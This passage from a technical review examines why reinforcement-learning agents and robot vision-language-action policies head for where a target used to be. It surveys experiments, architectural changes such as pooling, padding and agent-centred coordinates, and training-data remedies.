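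Flattening gives the network an easy way to use absolute position, and the layer after it may hold most of the network's capacity. Trumpp and colleagues count 84% of all weights in that layer in the standard version of this design. They also tested how such networks respond to shifts in Bigfish, another Procgen game, by moving all the characters the same distance against a fixed background and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed considerably in the flattened network and much less in one with global average pooling. A trained agent can therefore depend on absolute image position, but the reward in Bigfish was not always in one place, so the test provides no evidence about location goals.

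Leaked position may contribute to the maze agent's goal, but the evidence doesn't show that it is necessary. Because the mazes vary in size, the goal can't be based purely on coordinates, and the network could use the visible walls to locate the corner. Leaked position is a more plausible cause in mazes of constant size, where the corner never moves, but the agents could see the outer walls in those mazes too.

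### An experiment that would decide the matter

No published experiment appears to have trained the same fixed-goal agent with and without access to absolute position. The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues would suit a first test because the corner never moves, and four versions of the network would be enough.

| Version | Border | Final feature maps | Coordinates in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
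| A | Zero padding | Flattened | No |
| B | Zero padding | Global average pooling | No |
| C | Wraps around | Global average pooling | No |
| D | Wraps around | Global average pooling | Yes |

Version C would also have to avoid skipping cells, so that shifting its input could not change its output. Version D is version C with two extra input grids that contain each square's column and row. It serves as a control because replacing flattening with pooling also changes the network's size. In Trumpp and colleagues' double-width networks, this replacement reduced the number of weights from about 1.44 million to 0.41 million. If C sought the corner less often than A, its smaller size might be the reason. But if D sought the corner as often as A did, access to position would be the better explanation.

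Ordinary mazes would test whether leaked position is necessary. If C learned to solve mazes and still went to the corner after the cheese had moved, the visible walls would be enough. To test whether leaked position is sufficient, the mazes should have no visible corner. Corridors could continue from one edge to the opposite one, and the walls could be random while the cheese stayed in the same square. C could not learn to seek that square, because it could detect nothing except the cheese that set the square apart from others. If A sought the square and C sought the cheese after identical training, the result would parallel, in agents, Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment with red and green blocks.

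A second test could use agents that have already been trained. Suppose a 13-by-13 maze is always in the middle of a 21-by-21 grid during training. For the test, the maze moves four squares up and four to the right. The old location of its top-right corner is now inside the maze, and the new corner is at the edge of the grid. An agent that uses image coordinates should go to the old location if it is reachable, and one that uses the walls should go to the new corner. Researchers would need to test several shifts, because a network with flattening may become incompetent when everything appears in an unfamiliar place.

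For this reason, the tests should measure skill separately from preference. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this with agents in a maze that was always 5 by 5 squares, with no margin or dead ends. Each agent faced the same 1,000 new levels. A random agent usually reached one of the objects before time ran out, but took 96 steps on average, while a trained agent took 4. If we counted only which place an agent eventually reaches in the corner experiment, we could likewise mistake wandering for a goal.

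Training each of the four versions eight times would take about 21 hours on one graphics processor, based on the roughly 40 minutes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed for each ordinary training run in their corner task. Larger grids or layers that skip no cells would take longer.

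## Do current robot policies reach for where an object used to be?

Many current robot policies reach for where an object used to be, at least in simulation. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the object named in the instruction with another, five of six vision-language-action models (VLAs) closed the gripper at the object's old location in 796 of 800 episodes. The sixth, π0.5, did so in 121 of 200. A VLA may not need leaked image position to return to that location, because it can link the location to the instruction or to the general look of the scene.

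### Learning from demonstrations

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out a task. Every moment of a recording supplies camera images v and the movement a that followed, while the whole recording has a single instruction ℓ. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise

−E[log π(a | v, ℓ)],

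which is low when the policy gives the demonstrated movements a high probability.

In the setup that Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes, a policy receives two camera images and the gripper's position. It outputs six numbers for the hand's next movement and one for the gripper. Some models instead output the hand's absolute target position. Many VLAs predict a series of movements at once and carry out several before they process new images.

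### How LIBERO ties objects to places

LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is the most common test for VLAs. Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, contain ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the arm has to put a named grocery item into a basket.

The test starts each task from 50 fixed arrangements of the scene. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, measured how much these arrangements vary. In six of the ten Object tasks, the target object started in the same place every time, and in the other four its starting place varied by at most 1.9 cm. Every starting place was within 5 mm of one in the training demonstrations. Location therefore predicts the right movement almost perfectly in both training and the test, so a high score doesn't show whether a policy looks for the object.

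### The drop in LIBERO-PRO

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed LIBERO's objects, positions, instructions and surroundings one at a time. Its main position test swaps the starting regions of two objects (*RageVLA*, 2026) and leaves the instruction unchanged. The table compares published scores on ordinary LIBERO with success after the position change.

| Suite | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
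|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 98% → 0% | 92% → 0% | 98% → 38% |
| Object | 99% → about 0% | 98% → about 0% | 98% → 17% |
| Spatial | 98% → about 0% | 97% → about 0% | 98% → 20% |
| Long | 93% → about 0% | not reported → about 0% | 92% → 8% |

π0.5's averages conceal large differences between tasks. In the Goal suite, it succeeded in 88–98% of episodes on three tasks and in none on five others. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same suite, they got a similar average of 33%, but not on the same tasks. For example, success at putting cream cheese in a bowl was 98% in the first study and 0% in the second. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the results for single tasks.

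Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised sequences of movements. In their examples, the arm followed nearly the same path when they replaced the target object, removed it, or gave a nonsense instruction. The low success rates are weaker evidence of memorisation, because an arm can grasp the right object and still fail the task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the Spatial suite, the small model SmolVLA closed its gripper on the right object in 89% of episodes but never completed the task. The swap may often have moved something other than the object to be grasped. In the Object suite, SmolVLA never closed its gripper on the right object first.

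Newer policies do better. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports success rates of 58% on Object, 54% on Spatial, 37% on Goal and 20% on Long after the swap.

### Moving an object by a few centimetres

A swap can move an object so far that the task becomes harder for any policy, so Ide and colleagues moved the target just 4 to 12 cm and kept only placements where a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time. The table gives success rates in the Object suite when each model carried out ten movements between observations.

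| Model | Original places | Moved 4–12 cm |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% |

X-VLA and π0.5 have almost the same success rate at the original places, but their rates differ by 67 percentage points at the new ones. How often a model gets new images also matters. When π0.5 carried out 50 movements at a time, its success rate at the new places was only 40.2%, presumably because it had fewer chances to correct its course.

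Further training on fixed places can make a policy worse at new ones. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on single tasks, with no demonstrations from the new places. On one task, its success rate stayed at 100% at the original places but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% at the new ones.

### The scene or the instruction?

Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm went even if the task failed. Their Position test makes the requested object and another object swap places, but keeps the instruction. Their Task test keeps the scene but requests a different object in it. That object is not where it stood in its own training scenes.

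Suppose the soup was always on the left in training scenes with the instruction "pick up the soup", and the butter was always on the right in scenes with the instruction "pick up the butter". The soup scenes also contained butter, but at the back of the table. The tests then distinguish three ways a policy might choose where to reach.

| What determines the destination | Position test: soup now at the back, "pick up the soup" | Task test: soup scene, "pick up the butter" |
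|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut: the place that goes with this scene | Left | Left |
| Instruction shortcut: the place that goes with these words | Left | Right |
| Visual grounding: the named object's place in the image | Back | Back |

The Task test can separate the two shortcuts, but the Position test cannot, because its scene and instruction both point to the object's old location. The next table shows, for five tasks from the Object suite, the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each location.

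| Model | Position: old place | Position: moved object | Task: place for the scene | Task: place for the instruction | Task: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly used the scene shortcut, while the three π models mostly used the instruction shortcut. The π models therefore responded when the request changed, but usually by going to a different memorized location.

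One possible explanation is that robot training destroyed the models' ability to find a named object in an image. To check this, Zhang and colleagues moved an object and measured attention from the words for it to the image patches showing it. In π0.5, this attention was 6.4 times the average over the image, compared with 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In the four other models they measured, attention from the object's own name was only 0.8 to 1.5 times the average. π0.5 already had this higher attention before it was trained on LIBERO.

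### Why the demonstrations permit both shortcuts

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, explain with information theory why a policy might ignore its instruction. Let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The information that the instruction ℓ adds about the movement a, once the policy has the images v, is

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

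If each scene comes with only one instruction, the images determine the instruction and H(ℓ | v) is 0. A policy that ignores the instruction can then fit the demonstrations as well as one that uses it. If ten equally likely tasks share one scene, the instruction can add at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information.

Xu and colleagues argue that robot datasets usually resemble the first case, because recordings with different instructions rarely contain similar images. They conclude that training favours a policy based on vision alone. The inequality shows only that such a policy would lose little accuracy, not that training will produce it.

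The ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite share one scene, so we can use them to check the argument. Ide and colleagues tested several models by replacing the original instruction with one for another task in that scene. Each model completed the requested task in 76–99% of episodes and never completed the original one. This included SmolVLA, even though it had mostly followed the scene rather than the instruction in the Object suite. We would expect this result if models learn to use instructions when the scene doesn't reveal the task. However, every object was still in its usual place, so the result is not evidence of visual grounding.

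The argument doesn't explain the instruction shortcut, but a similar one does. Let p be the target's place, to the nearest few centimetres. Once the policy has the instruction, the images can add at most

I(p; v | ℓ) ≤ H(p | ℓ).

In the Object suite, the instruction determines the target's position to within about 2 cm, so the right-hand side is close to 0. A policy can therefore learn to predict this position from the instruction and use the images only for small corrections. The demonstrations fit the scene shortcut, the instruction shortcut and visual grounding equally well.

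### Two pathways in π0.5

Attention to the moved object does not show that π0.5 uses this information to move the arm. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking parts of the network. π0.5 has tokens for image patches, for the words of the instruction and for the upcoming movements. The instruction can reach the movement tokens in two ways:

- On the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, and the movement tokens then attend to the image tokens.
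- On the direct pathway, the movement tokens attend to the instruction itself.

The researchers cut a pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer. Cutting the grounding pathway would make no difference if π0.5 did not use its visual grounding. If the direct pathway was sending the arm to the wrong place, cutting it should make the arm reach the moved object more often.

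In two of the five tasks, the requested object was now where another task's target had been in training, so the arm could have reached it just by moving to a location learned in training. The researchers didn't count these reaches, which left 29 in 200 episodes for the unmodified model.

| Pathway cut | Closed on moved object | Closed at old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
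| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The last column includes the two tasks missing from the first, which is why completions can outnumber reaches.)

π0.5 thus relies on visual grounding to reach moved objects, and the direct pathway interferes with this. Without the direct pathway, it reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with everything in its original place. In a larger repeat with original scenes, it reached the object in 249 of 250 episodes without the direct pathway and 213 of 250 without the grounding pathway. Either pathway is usually enough in familiar scenes, so training creates little pressure to rely on one over the other.

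Another test examined what information travels along the direct pathway. The image tokens received the correct instruction, to pick up the orange juice, while the movement tokens received the instruction for a second object. The gripper first closed at the second object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the movement tokens received the correct instruction or none at all. When the image tokens received no instruction, the gripper went to the second object's training place in all 50 episodes if the movement tokens received that object's instruction, and in 30 if they received none.

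The old location also comes from sources other than the direct pathway. With both pathways cut, the instruction could not influence the movements, yet the gripper still closed at the old place in 86 of 200 episodes, so the images alone must have led it there. In π0, cutting the direct pathway did not help, and the gripper closed at the old place in 198 of 200 episodes. The pathways also overlap, because the instruction tokens attend to the image before the movement tokens attend to the instruction tokens.

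### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned these cuts into a correction that needs no training, which they call Pathway-Separated Guidance. π0.5 generates its movements by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten small steps. At each step, the network computes a velocity v, which determines how the numbers change. The method computes v again with each pathway blocked and takes the differences:

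v_g = v − v(image tokens cannot attend to object names),

v_d = v − v(movement tokens cannot attend to the instruction).

It then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d, where a = 5 and b = 1.

For example, suppose positive numbers point towards the object's new place and negative numbers towards its old place. If v is −2, but would be −3 without the grounding pathway and +1 without the direct pathway, then v_g is 1 and v_d is −3. This gives ṽ = −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, so the movement now points towards the new place.

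An earlier method, CAG, strengthens the instruction's total effect. In this example, if the velocity without any instruction were 0, that effect would be −2, and doubling it would push the arm harder towards the old place.

| Measure | π0.5 | With CAG | With separate guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object suite after swap: target reached | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Object suite after swap: task completed | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
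| Three suites after swap: target reached | 62.6% | 61.1% | 76.5% |
| Three suites after swap: task completed | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary LIBERO: task completed | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

The researchers had chosen a and b using some of the tasks and starting arrangements that were also used in the evaluation. On Object episodes where neither the task nor the starting arrangement had been used to choose a and b, the share of targets reached still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

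The correction works only if the model can already find the object. Reaches to the milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50, but reaches to the barbecue sauce stayed at 0. The model's attention was nearly the same for the sauce's name as for other names. The correction produced only 6 reaches in 500 episodes on π0, whose attention did not follow moved objects.

The correction is also less effective when the target has moved far. For targets in the Goal suite that had moved more than 30 cm, the correction raised the share that the robot reached from 24% to 50%. Replacing v_g with a push towards the object's true position raised that share to 81%, so a stronger signal about the target would help further.

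### Where might the old location be stored?

A policy that outputs relative movements has to compute something like

p − g,

where p is the target's position and g is the gripper's. With visual grounding, p comes from the image and the instruction together. With the instruction shortcut, p depends only on the words, so "soup" effectively stands for one point in the robot's workspace. The network doesn't need the object's position in the image for this.

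It still needs g. The version of π0.5 that Zhang and colleagues tested received only images and the instruction, so it probably inferred g from how the arm looked. The main camera did not move, so absolute image position could help the model locate the arm, rather than the object.

If a dataset records movements in the robot's base frame, and the object and the arm start in nearly the same places every time, each instruction always comes with nearly the same series of commands, so it is easy to learn a direct link from instruction to movement. A policy that outputs absolute positions could learn one target position per instruction. X-VLA outputs absolute positions and did poorly when objects moved slightly, but π0 outputs relative movements and did even worse, so the output format cannot be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues express movements in the camera's frame instead of the robot's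 base frame.

Leaked image position could have contributed to these results, because none of the experiments removed it from the image features. When both pathways were cut, for example, π0.5 may have recognised the scene and repeated a familiar movement, or it may have moved towards a fixed location in the image. Moving only the camera would help distinguish these possibilities. A policy that learned a place relative to the robot's base should still go to the same point on the table, whereas one that learned an image location should go somewhere else.

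It is also unclear whether the arm is heading for a place or repeating a movement. Zhang and colleagues moved objects in the Goal suite by various distances and left their old places empty. π0 reached 42.5% of the targets that had moved less than 20 cm but none that had moved farther. They suggest that the instruction selects a familiar movement and that vision adjusts it near the end. An arm that headed for a learned location and corrected its aim on arrival would produce the same results. Tests with new starting positions or obstacles would distinguish these explanations.

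## Which architectural changes reduce location shortcuts, and what do they cost?

Designers can change how a network handles the image border, replace flattening with pooling, or measure positions and movements from the agent instead of a fixed origin. Measuring from the agent has the best direct evidence. After the target had moved sideways, robots that no longer received readings of their own position completed tasks in 64% of trials, compared with 6% for robots that still received them. The border and pooling changes make networks less sensitive to shifts, but researchers have not tested whether they stop an agent from seeking the reward's old location. None of these changes rules out proxy goals such as "move right" or "go to the wall".

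### Full convolution and circular padding

With ordinary zero padding, a filter's response to an object at the edge can fall outside the feature map. Full convolution enlarges the map to keep that response, while circular padding moves it to the opposite edge. With either method, global max pooling after a single convolutional layer gives the same result wherever the object is.

Full convolution makes a stack of layers exactly invariant to location only under certain conditions. It does so when the background is black, no layer skips cells or adds a bias, and the activation function leaves zeros unchanged. On an endless image, every cell outside the enlarged map would then be zero, matching the next layer's padding. The stack therefore computes the same values as it would on an endless image, and their maximum or sum doesn't depend on where the object is. This argument fails with biases,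 because those outside cells would no longer be zero on an endless image, while the padding still would be.

Circular padding works with biases too. If no layer skips cells, shifting an image with wraparound shifts every feature map by the same amount. The drawback is that objects at opposite edges become neighbours.

In 2020, Kayhan and van Gemert tested full convolution on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They trained four ResNets from scratch, shifted each test image diagonally one pixel at a time for 64 steps, and averaged accuracy over all shifts. They also tested BlurPool, an earlier method that blurs feature maps before a layer skips cells, so that the result depends less on how an object lines up with the remaining cells.

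| Network | Ordinary padding | Full convolution | Ordinary padding with BlurPool | Full convolution with BlurPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.43% | 82.74% | 81.96% | 83.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.06% | 85.66% | 83.73% | 86.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.36% | 87.92% | 87.50% | 88.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 86.95% | 87.78% | 88.22% | 88.73% |

Every network did best with both methods together, as we would expect if borders and skipped cells are separate causes of the problem. Full convolution helped ResNet-101 least. Kayhan and van Gemert suggest that this network has enough filters to learn separate versions of an object for different locations.

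ResNet-18 kept much of its sensitivity to shifts even with full convolution and BlurPool. With ordinary padding, it classified two random shifts of an image the same way 86.4% of the time. Full convolution raised this to 88.4%, removing about a seventh of the disagreements, and adding BlurPool raised it to 90.0%.

Full convolution helped more when training data was scarce. With 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with all the images it made little difference. On UCF101, a collection of about 13,000 video clips of human actions, it raised a ResNet-34's accuracy from 37.0% to 46.9%. Full convolution may help more on small datasets because they are more likely to contain accidental links between position and class. But it also gives the network larger feature maps, so the loss of position information may not be the only reason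 for the gains.

Those larger feature maps take more computation. Each layer with filters three cells wide adds two rows and two columns, and ResNet-50 took 15% longer to train. Circular padding takes no more computation than zero padding.

Full convolution relies on pooling to discard the feature map's individual cells, because the border is still visible in them. Islam and colleagues found that position was easier to read when they added a second row of zeros to their probe's padding, which amounts to full convolution for the probe's 3-by-3 filter. A network that flattens its feature maps or labels every pixel could therefore still use position. In vision transformers, researchers have instead used distances that wrap around the image's edges, or removed the directions that encode position from the final features.

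### Pooling in game-playing agents

Trumpp and colleagues began studying flattening after a programming mistake. They meant to remove weights throughout an Impala-CNN but removed them only from the layer after flattening, and the agent still played well. They then added global average pooling before that layer and called the result Impoola-CNN. In a double-width network, the pooling averages each of 64 channels over its 64 cells, which reduces the layer's input from 4,096 values to 64.

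Agents trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and were then tested on new levels. On the new levels, the largest Impoola-CNN scored 17% higher than the largest Impala-CNN, with 35% fewer weights. The two designs scored close to each other on the training levels, so Impoola-CNN's advantage was mainly in generalization. In a harder setting, with 1,000 levels and four times as much training, Impoola-CNN did better on both training and new levels.

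In their test of sensitivity to shifts in Bigfish, the researchers moved the characters by up to eight pixels in each direction and computed

s = Σₐ |p(a | original) − p(a | shifted)|,

where p is the probability of action a. If a shift changes the probabilities of three actions from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, then s is 0.6. Global average pooling lowered s more than global max pooling did.

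The researchers also tried averaging each quarter of the feature map separately, as a compromise. Later layers then receive information about which quarter a feature is in, but no separate value for each cell. This network was more sensitive to shifts than Impoola-CNN. It scored between the flattened network and Impoola-CNN in games with a fixed view, and matched the flattened network in games with an agent-centred view.

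Flattening can help when the view follows the agent, because each cell then keeps the same position relative to the agent. The flattened network had an early advantage in CoinRun and Ninja, which have such views, but not in Caveflyer, which also has one. In the harder setting, the advantage shrank and Impoola-CNN finished ahead.

Pooling also removes many weights, so the gains may not come from reduced sensitivity to position. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar and Castro, 2025) argues that the connection between the convolutional layers and the next layer is too large and poorly structured. Its Atari-playing agents did better when 90% of the weights were removed from this connection alone. Treating each location's features as a token, with weights shared between tokens, also helped. Global pooling discards the spatial layout, but neither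 of these changes does.

Average pooling still did better than both. It also did better than global max pooling, which leaves the same number of weights, so the number of weights cannot fully explain its advantage. Sokar and Castro suggest that an average retains more information than a maximum. When Trumpp and colleagues compared methods on Procgen, a token-based method helped but removing weights did not. However, they removed weights from the whole network, which had also worked less well for Sokar and Castro.

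Neither study moved the reward to a new kind of place. In new CoinRun levels, the coin is still at the right end, so an agent that runs right can score as well as one that looks for the coin. A higher score on new levels is therefore not evidence that pooling prevents goal misgeneralization. Pooling also doesn't guarantee that position is lost, because separate channels can still encode it, as Islam and colleagues showed.

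### Views and coordinates centred on the agent

Designers can change the network's input so that the agent is always at the center, instead of making the network insensitive to shifts. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020), Ye, Khalifa and colleagues shifted the image to keep the agent in the middle, rotated it so that the agent always faced up, and cropped out everything far from the agent. Agents with these views did better on new levels of several arcade games, even after training on only five levels. However, cropping prevents the agent from seeing distant objects.

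*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) tested whether the benefit came from hiding part of the agent's surroundings, perhaps because this forced the agent to remember what it had seen. The researchers compared a scrolling view twice as large as the room, which kept everything visible, with a fixed view of the same size. They concluded that the benefit came from the constant frame of reference. The agent had taken longer to train with the smaller scrolling view, which hid part of the room.

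Agents that receive a list of objects and coordinates instead of an image allow a simpler version of this change. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the position of an anchor, usually the player, from the position of every object:

p̃ᵢ = pᵢ − p_anchor.

In the Atari game Asterix, the player might be at (1, 0) and a cauldron at (1, 5), or the player at (3, 4) and the cauldron at (3, 9). Measured from the player, the cauldron is at (0, 5) in both cases, so the agent has to learn the response only once.

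Across 13 Atari games, switching from absolute to relative coordinates raised a transformer's score from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is human level. A simpler fully connected network improved from 0.62 to 0.77. In modified versions of the games not seen in training, the transformer lost 4% of its score with relative coordinates and 30% with absolute ones.

The method needs an anchor that is always present and relevant to the agent's decisions. It also discards the anchor's own absolute position, although Derstroff and colleagues note that stationary objects can serve as landmarks. In fact, a single stationary object is enough to recover what the subtraction removed. If a wall is always at w, its relative position is

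p̃_wall = w − p_player,

so the player's position is w − p̃_wall. A network can compute this with one layer. Relative coordinates thus make absolute position less available than the distances between objects, but they don't remove it from an input that contains a fixed landmark.

### Robot movements in local coordinates

Robots can use absolute position even more directly, because many policies receive the position of the robot's hand as an input. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained π0 on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder, which always stood in the same place on a table 80 cm high. They then changed the table's height and ran 30 trials under each condition.

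| Input about the hand's position | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Position adjusted for the table's height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| None | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| None, with two wide-angle cameras at the wrist | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is close to a causal test because the researchers changed only the reported position. They set it to what it would have been at the original table, and the arm succeeded every time. The policy's movements evidently depended on absolute height.

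Removing this input helps only if the policy's outputs are relative too. When the hand is just above the holder, a camera at the wrist records nearly the same image wherever the holder stands. The correct next movement is also the same, although the absolute position it leads to is different. Policies that output absolute positions failed every trial when the height or the holder's place changed. So did policies that output changes in joint angles, because the same change moves the hand differently when the arm starts in a different posture.

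With relative hand movements and wide-angle wrist cameras, the arm succeeded in 58% of trials after the holder had moved 5 or 10 cm. Removing the fixed overhead camera raised this to 100%. When the holder had moved 20 cm, the arm never succeeded with the overhead camera and succeeded in 80% of trials without it. Zhao and colleagues explain that moving an object makes the overhead images unfamiliar, while the wrist cameras can still record familiar ones. The policy might also have learned the holder's location in the overhead image, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

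On LIBERO, π0.5 often returned to where objects used to be, even without a position input. A fixed camera may also help explain this, although weakening the model's direct link from instruction to movement helped there too.

Policies without a position input depend heavily on what their cameras show. With only the overhead camera, they succeeded 22% of the time after changes in height and 13% after sideways moves. Moving the robot and its table to a new room may require further training. In two-armed robots, the idle arm occasionally moved unexpectedly.

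Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, change the axes in which a VLA describes its movements. At each step, the policy predicts a rotation R, chooses a movement in the rotated frame, and converts it back:

Δx = R Δx_local.

Opening a drawer by 2 cm might be (2, 0, 0) or (0, 2, 0) in the robot's usual coordinates, depending on which way the drawer faces. In a frame that turns with the drawer, it can be (2, 0, 0) in both cases. The policy also builds its movements from a small set of shared patterns called prototypes.

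The table gives success rates on LIBERO-plus, a version of LIBERO with seven kinds of changes. Of the earlier models compared, OpenVLA-OFT did best on ordinary LIBERO.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | Best earlier model for this change | Local frame and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 59.7% | 66.4% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 50.3% | 66.0% |
| Layout | 77.1% | 77.1% | 82.1% |
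| Lighting | 85.8% | 87.9% | 98.3% |

Yang and colleagues credit the local frame with the gains under camera and robot changes. But the gain over OpenVLA-OFT was larger under lighting changes than under camera changes, and lighting doesn't change a scene's geometry. They tested the frame and the prototypes separately only on ordinary LIBERO, where the frame alone raised success from 93.8% to 94.7%, the prototypes alone to 94.4%, and both together to 96.9%.

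The frame also only rotates the axes and does not move the origin to the object, so a policy could still aim for a memorised point and describe the movement towards it in rotated coordinates. The results therefore support the claim that the method is robust to some changes, but they are weak evidence that it stops an arm from reaching for an object's old location.

### When a task needs position

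Removing position information can hurt performance on tasks that depend on it. In their 2021 study of padding, Islam and colleagues trained DeepLabv3 to label street scenes and several other networks to recognise textures. The table shows the overlap between predicted and true regions for street scenes, and ResNet-50's accuracy on two texture datasets.

| Task | Zero padding | Mirrored pixels | No padding |
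|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, whole image | 74.0% | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| Street scenes, outermost 5% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Textures, GTOS-Mobile | 81.7% | 85.0% | 76.3% |
| Textures, DTD | 70.6% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that position from zero padding helps with street scenes, where roads tend to be at the bottom, but not with textures, which can look the same anywhere. Padding with mirrored pixels did better than zeros on both texture datasets, which fits this view. For street scenes, however, zeros were ahead by only 0.1 points overall and 0.7 near the edge. The earlier experiment that switched off DeepLabv3's position channels is better evidence that the network needs position.

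Removing padding hurt every task, including texture recognition, so the loss of position information cannot be the main reason performance fell. Without padding, the network also loses some of the content at the edges. Removing padding does not prevent location shortcuts either, as the red and green block experiment showed.

### Why directions and landmarks remain

A perfectly translation-invariant policy can still follow the rule "move right", as the CoinRun agent did. It can also follow "go to the wall", because shifting the agent and the wall together doesn't change the direction from the agent to the wall. Exact invariance rules out only goals tied to a place in the image, such as "go to column 50".

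Ye and colleagues found that agents could learn a directional proxy even with an agent-centred view. In their game Simple Zelda, the agent started in the middle of a level without walls and had to fetch a key and reach a door. Both were always on the left in training and on the right in the test. The agents learned to go left and rarely won the test levels, even when the view was cropped and rotated, which should have hidden which way was left. The picture of the agent's own character turned with the view, and the agents used its orientation to tell direction. The researchers replaced the character with a plain square and randomised its starting direction.

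Rotation would not remove the proxy in CoinRun, because gravity shows which way is down and the coin is always to the right. A designer could require the policy to treat mirror images alike, so that

π(left | x) = π(right | Mx),

where π gives the probability of an action and M mirrors the image. But if a view is its own mirror image, left and right must then have the same probability. With the coin still out of sight, such an agent could not use the fact that levels run from left to right, which is useful for finding the coin.

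Landmarks are even harder to remove. An agent has to detect walls to get past them, so the network cannot discard information about them. If the coin is next to the end wall in every training level, an architecture that lets the agent detect both does not favor learning to seek the coin over learning to seek the wall.

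## Which changes to training data reduce location shortcuts?

The most direct remedy is to move the target within the scene during training, so that its old location no longer predicts the reward. In CoinRun, a little variation helped a lot. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of levels, and Shah and colleagues varied its position only within the last 20% of every level. Mazes need more levels with a moved target, though some training methods can use fewer if they repeat the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the achievable reward. Shifting the whole image, a common alternative, changes the target's pixel coordinates but leaves it in the same corner of the maze.

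### Shifting the image or moving the target

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes random shifts as the most common kind of augmentation for agents that learn from pixels. A random shift adds a border around the image, then crops it back to its original size at a random position, as *Dream to Generalize* (2025) explains. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), the shifts were at most 4 pixels in each direction.

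Each square in Langosco and colleagues' maze task is 2.56 pixels wide, so a 4-pixel shift is about 1.6 squares. The table compares such a shift with moving the cheese.

| | Shift the image | Move the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel coordinates of the cheese | Change | Change |
| Place of the cheese relative to the outer walls | Stays the same | Changes |
| Route from the mouse to the cheese | Stays the same | Changes |
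| Result of "go to the top right corner" | Still reaches the cheese | Usually misses the cheese |

Adding more shifted images therefore cannot rule out the corner as a goal, and even a rule tied to image coordinates could still work after a small shift. The Impala-CNN halves its resolution three times, so neighbouring cells of its final feature maps are 8 pixels apart, and a 4-pixel shift moves an object by only half a cell. After flattening, the weights for the top right cells would still receive much of the signal from the corner.

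In full-size mazes, larger shifts can push the top right square out of view, because it touches the edge of the image. This happens when the picture moves 3 or more pixels up or to the right, which would occur in about 40% of copies with shifts of up to 4 pixels in each direction. If the agent is still trained to take the same action on these copies, it learns to head for the corner without seeing any cheese, which could even strengthen the proxy.

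Robot experiments also suggest that varying the image cannot replace varying the scene. In *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025), policies trained with visual changes did not generalize well to different table heights, while policies trained with different table heights also generalized to visual changes to some degree.

### What random shifts do for game-playing agents

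Training on shifted copies can distort updates in reinforcement learning. PPO, the algorithm used to train most of the agents discussed here, weights its updates by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. This ratio should be 1 until the policy changes. But if the network gives an action a probability of 0.5 on the original image and 0.1 on the shifted copy, computing the new probability from the copy makes the ratio 0.2 even though the policy is the same.

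Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by keeping the original images for the main PPO objective and adding two penalties:

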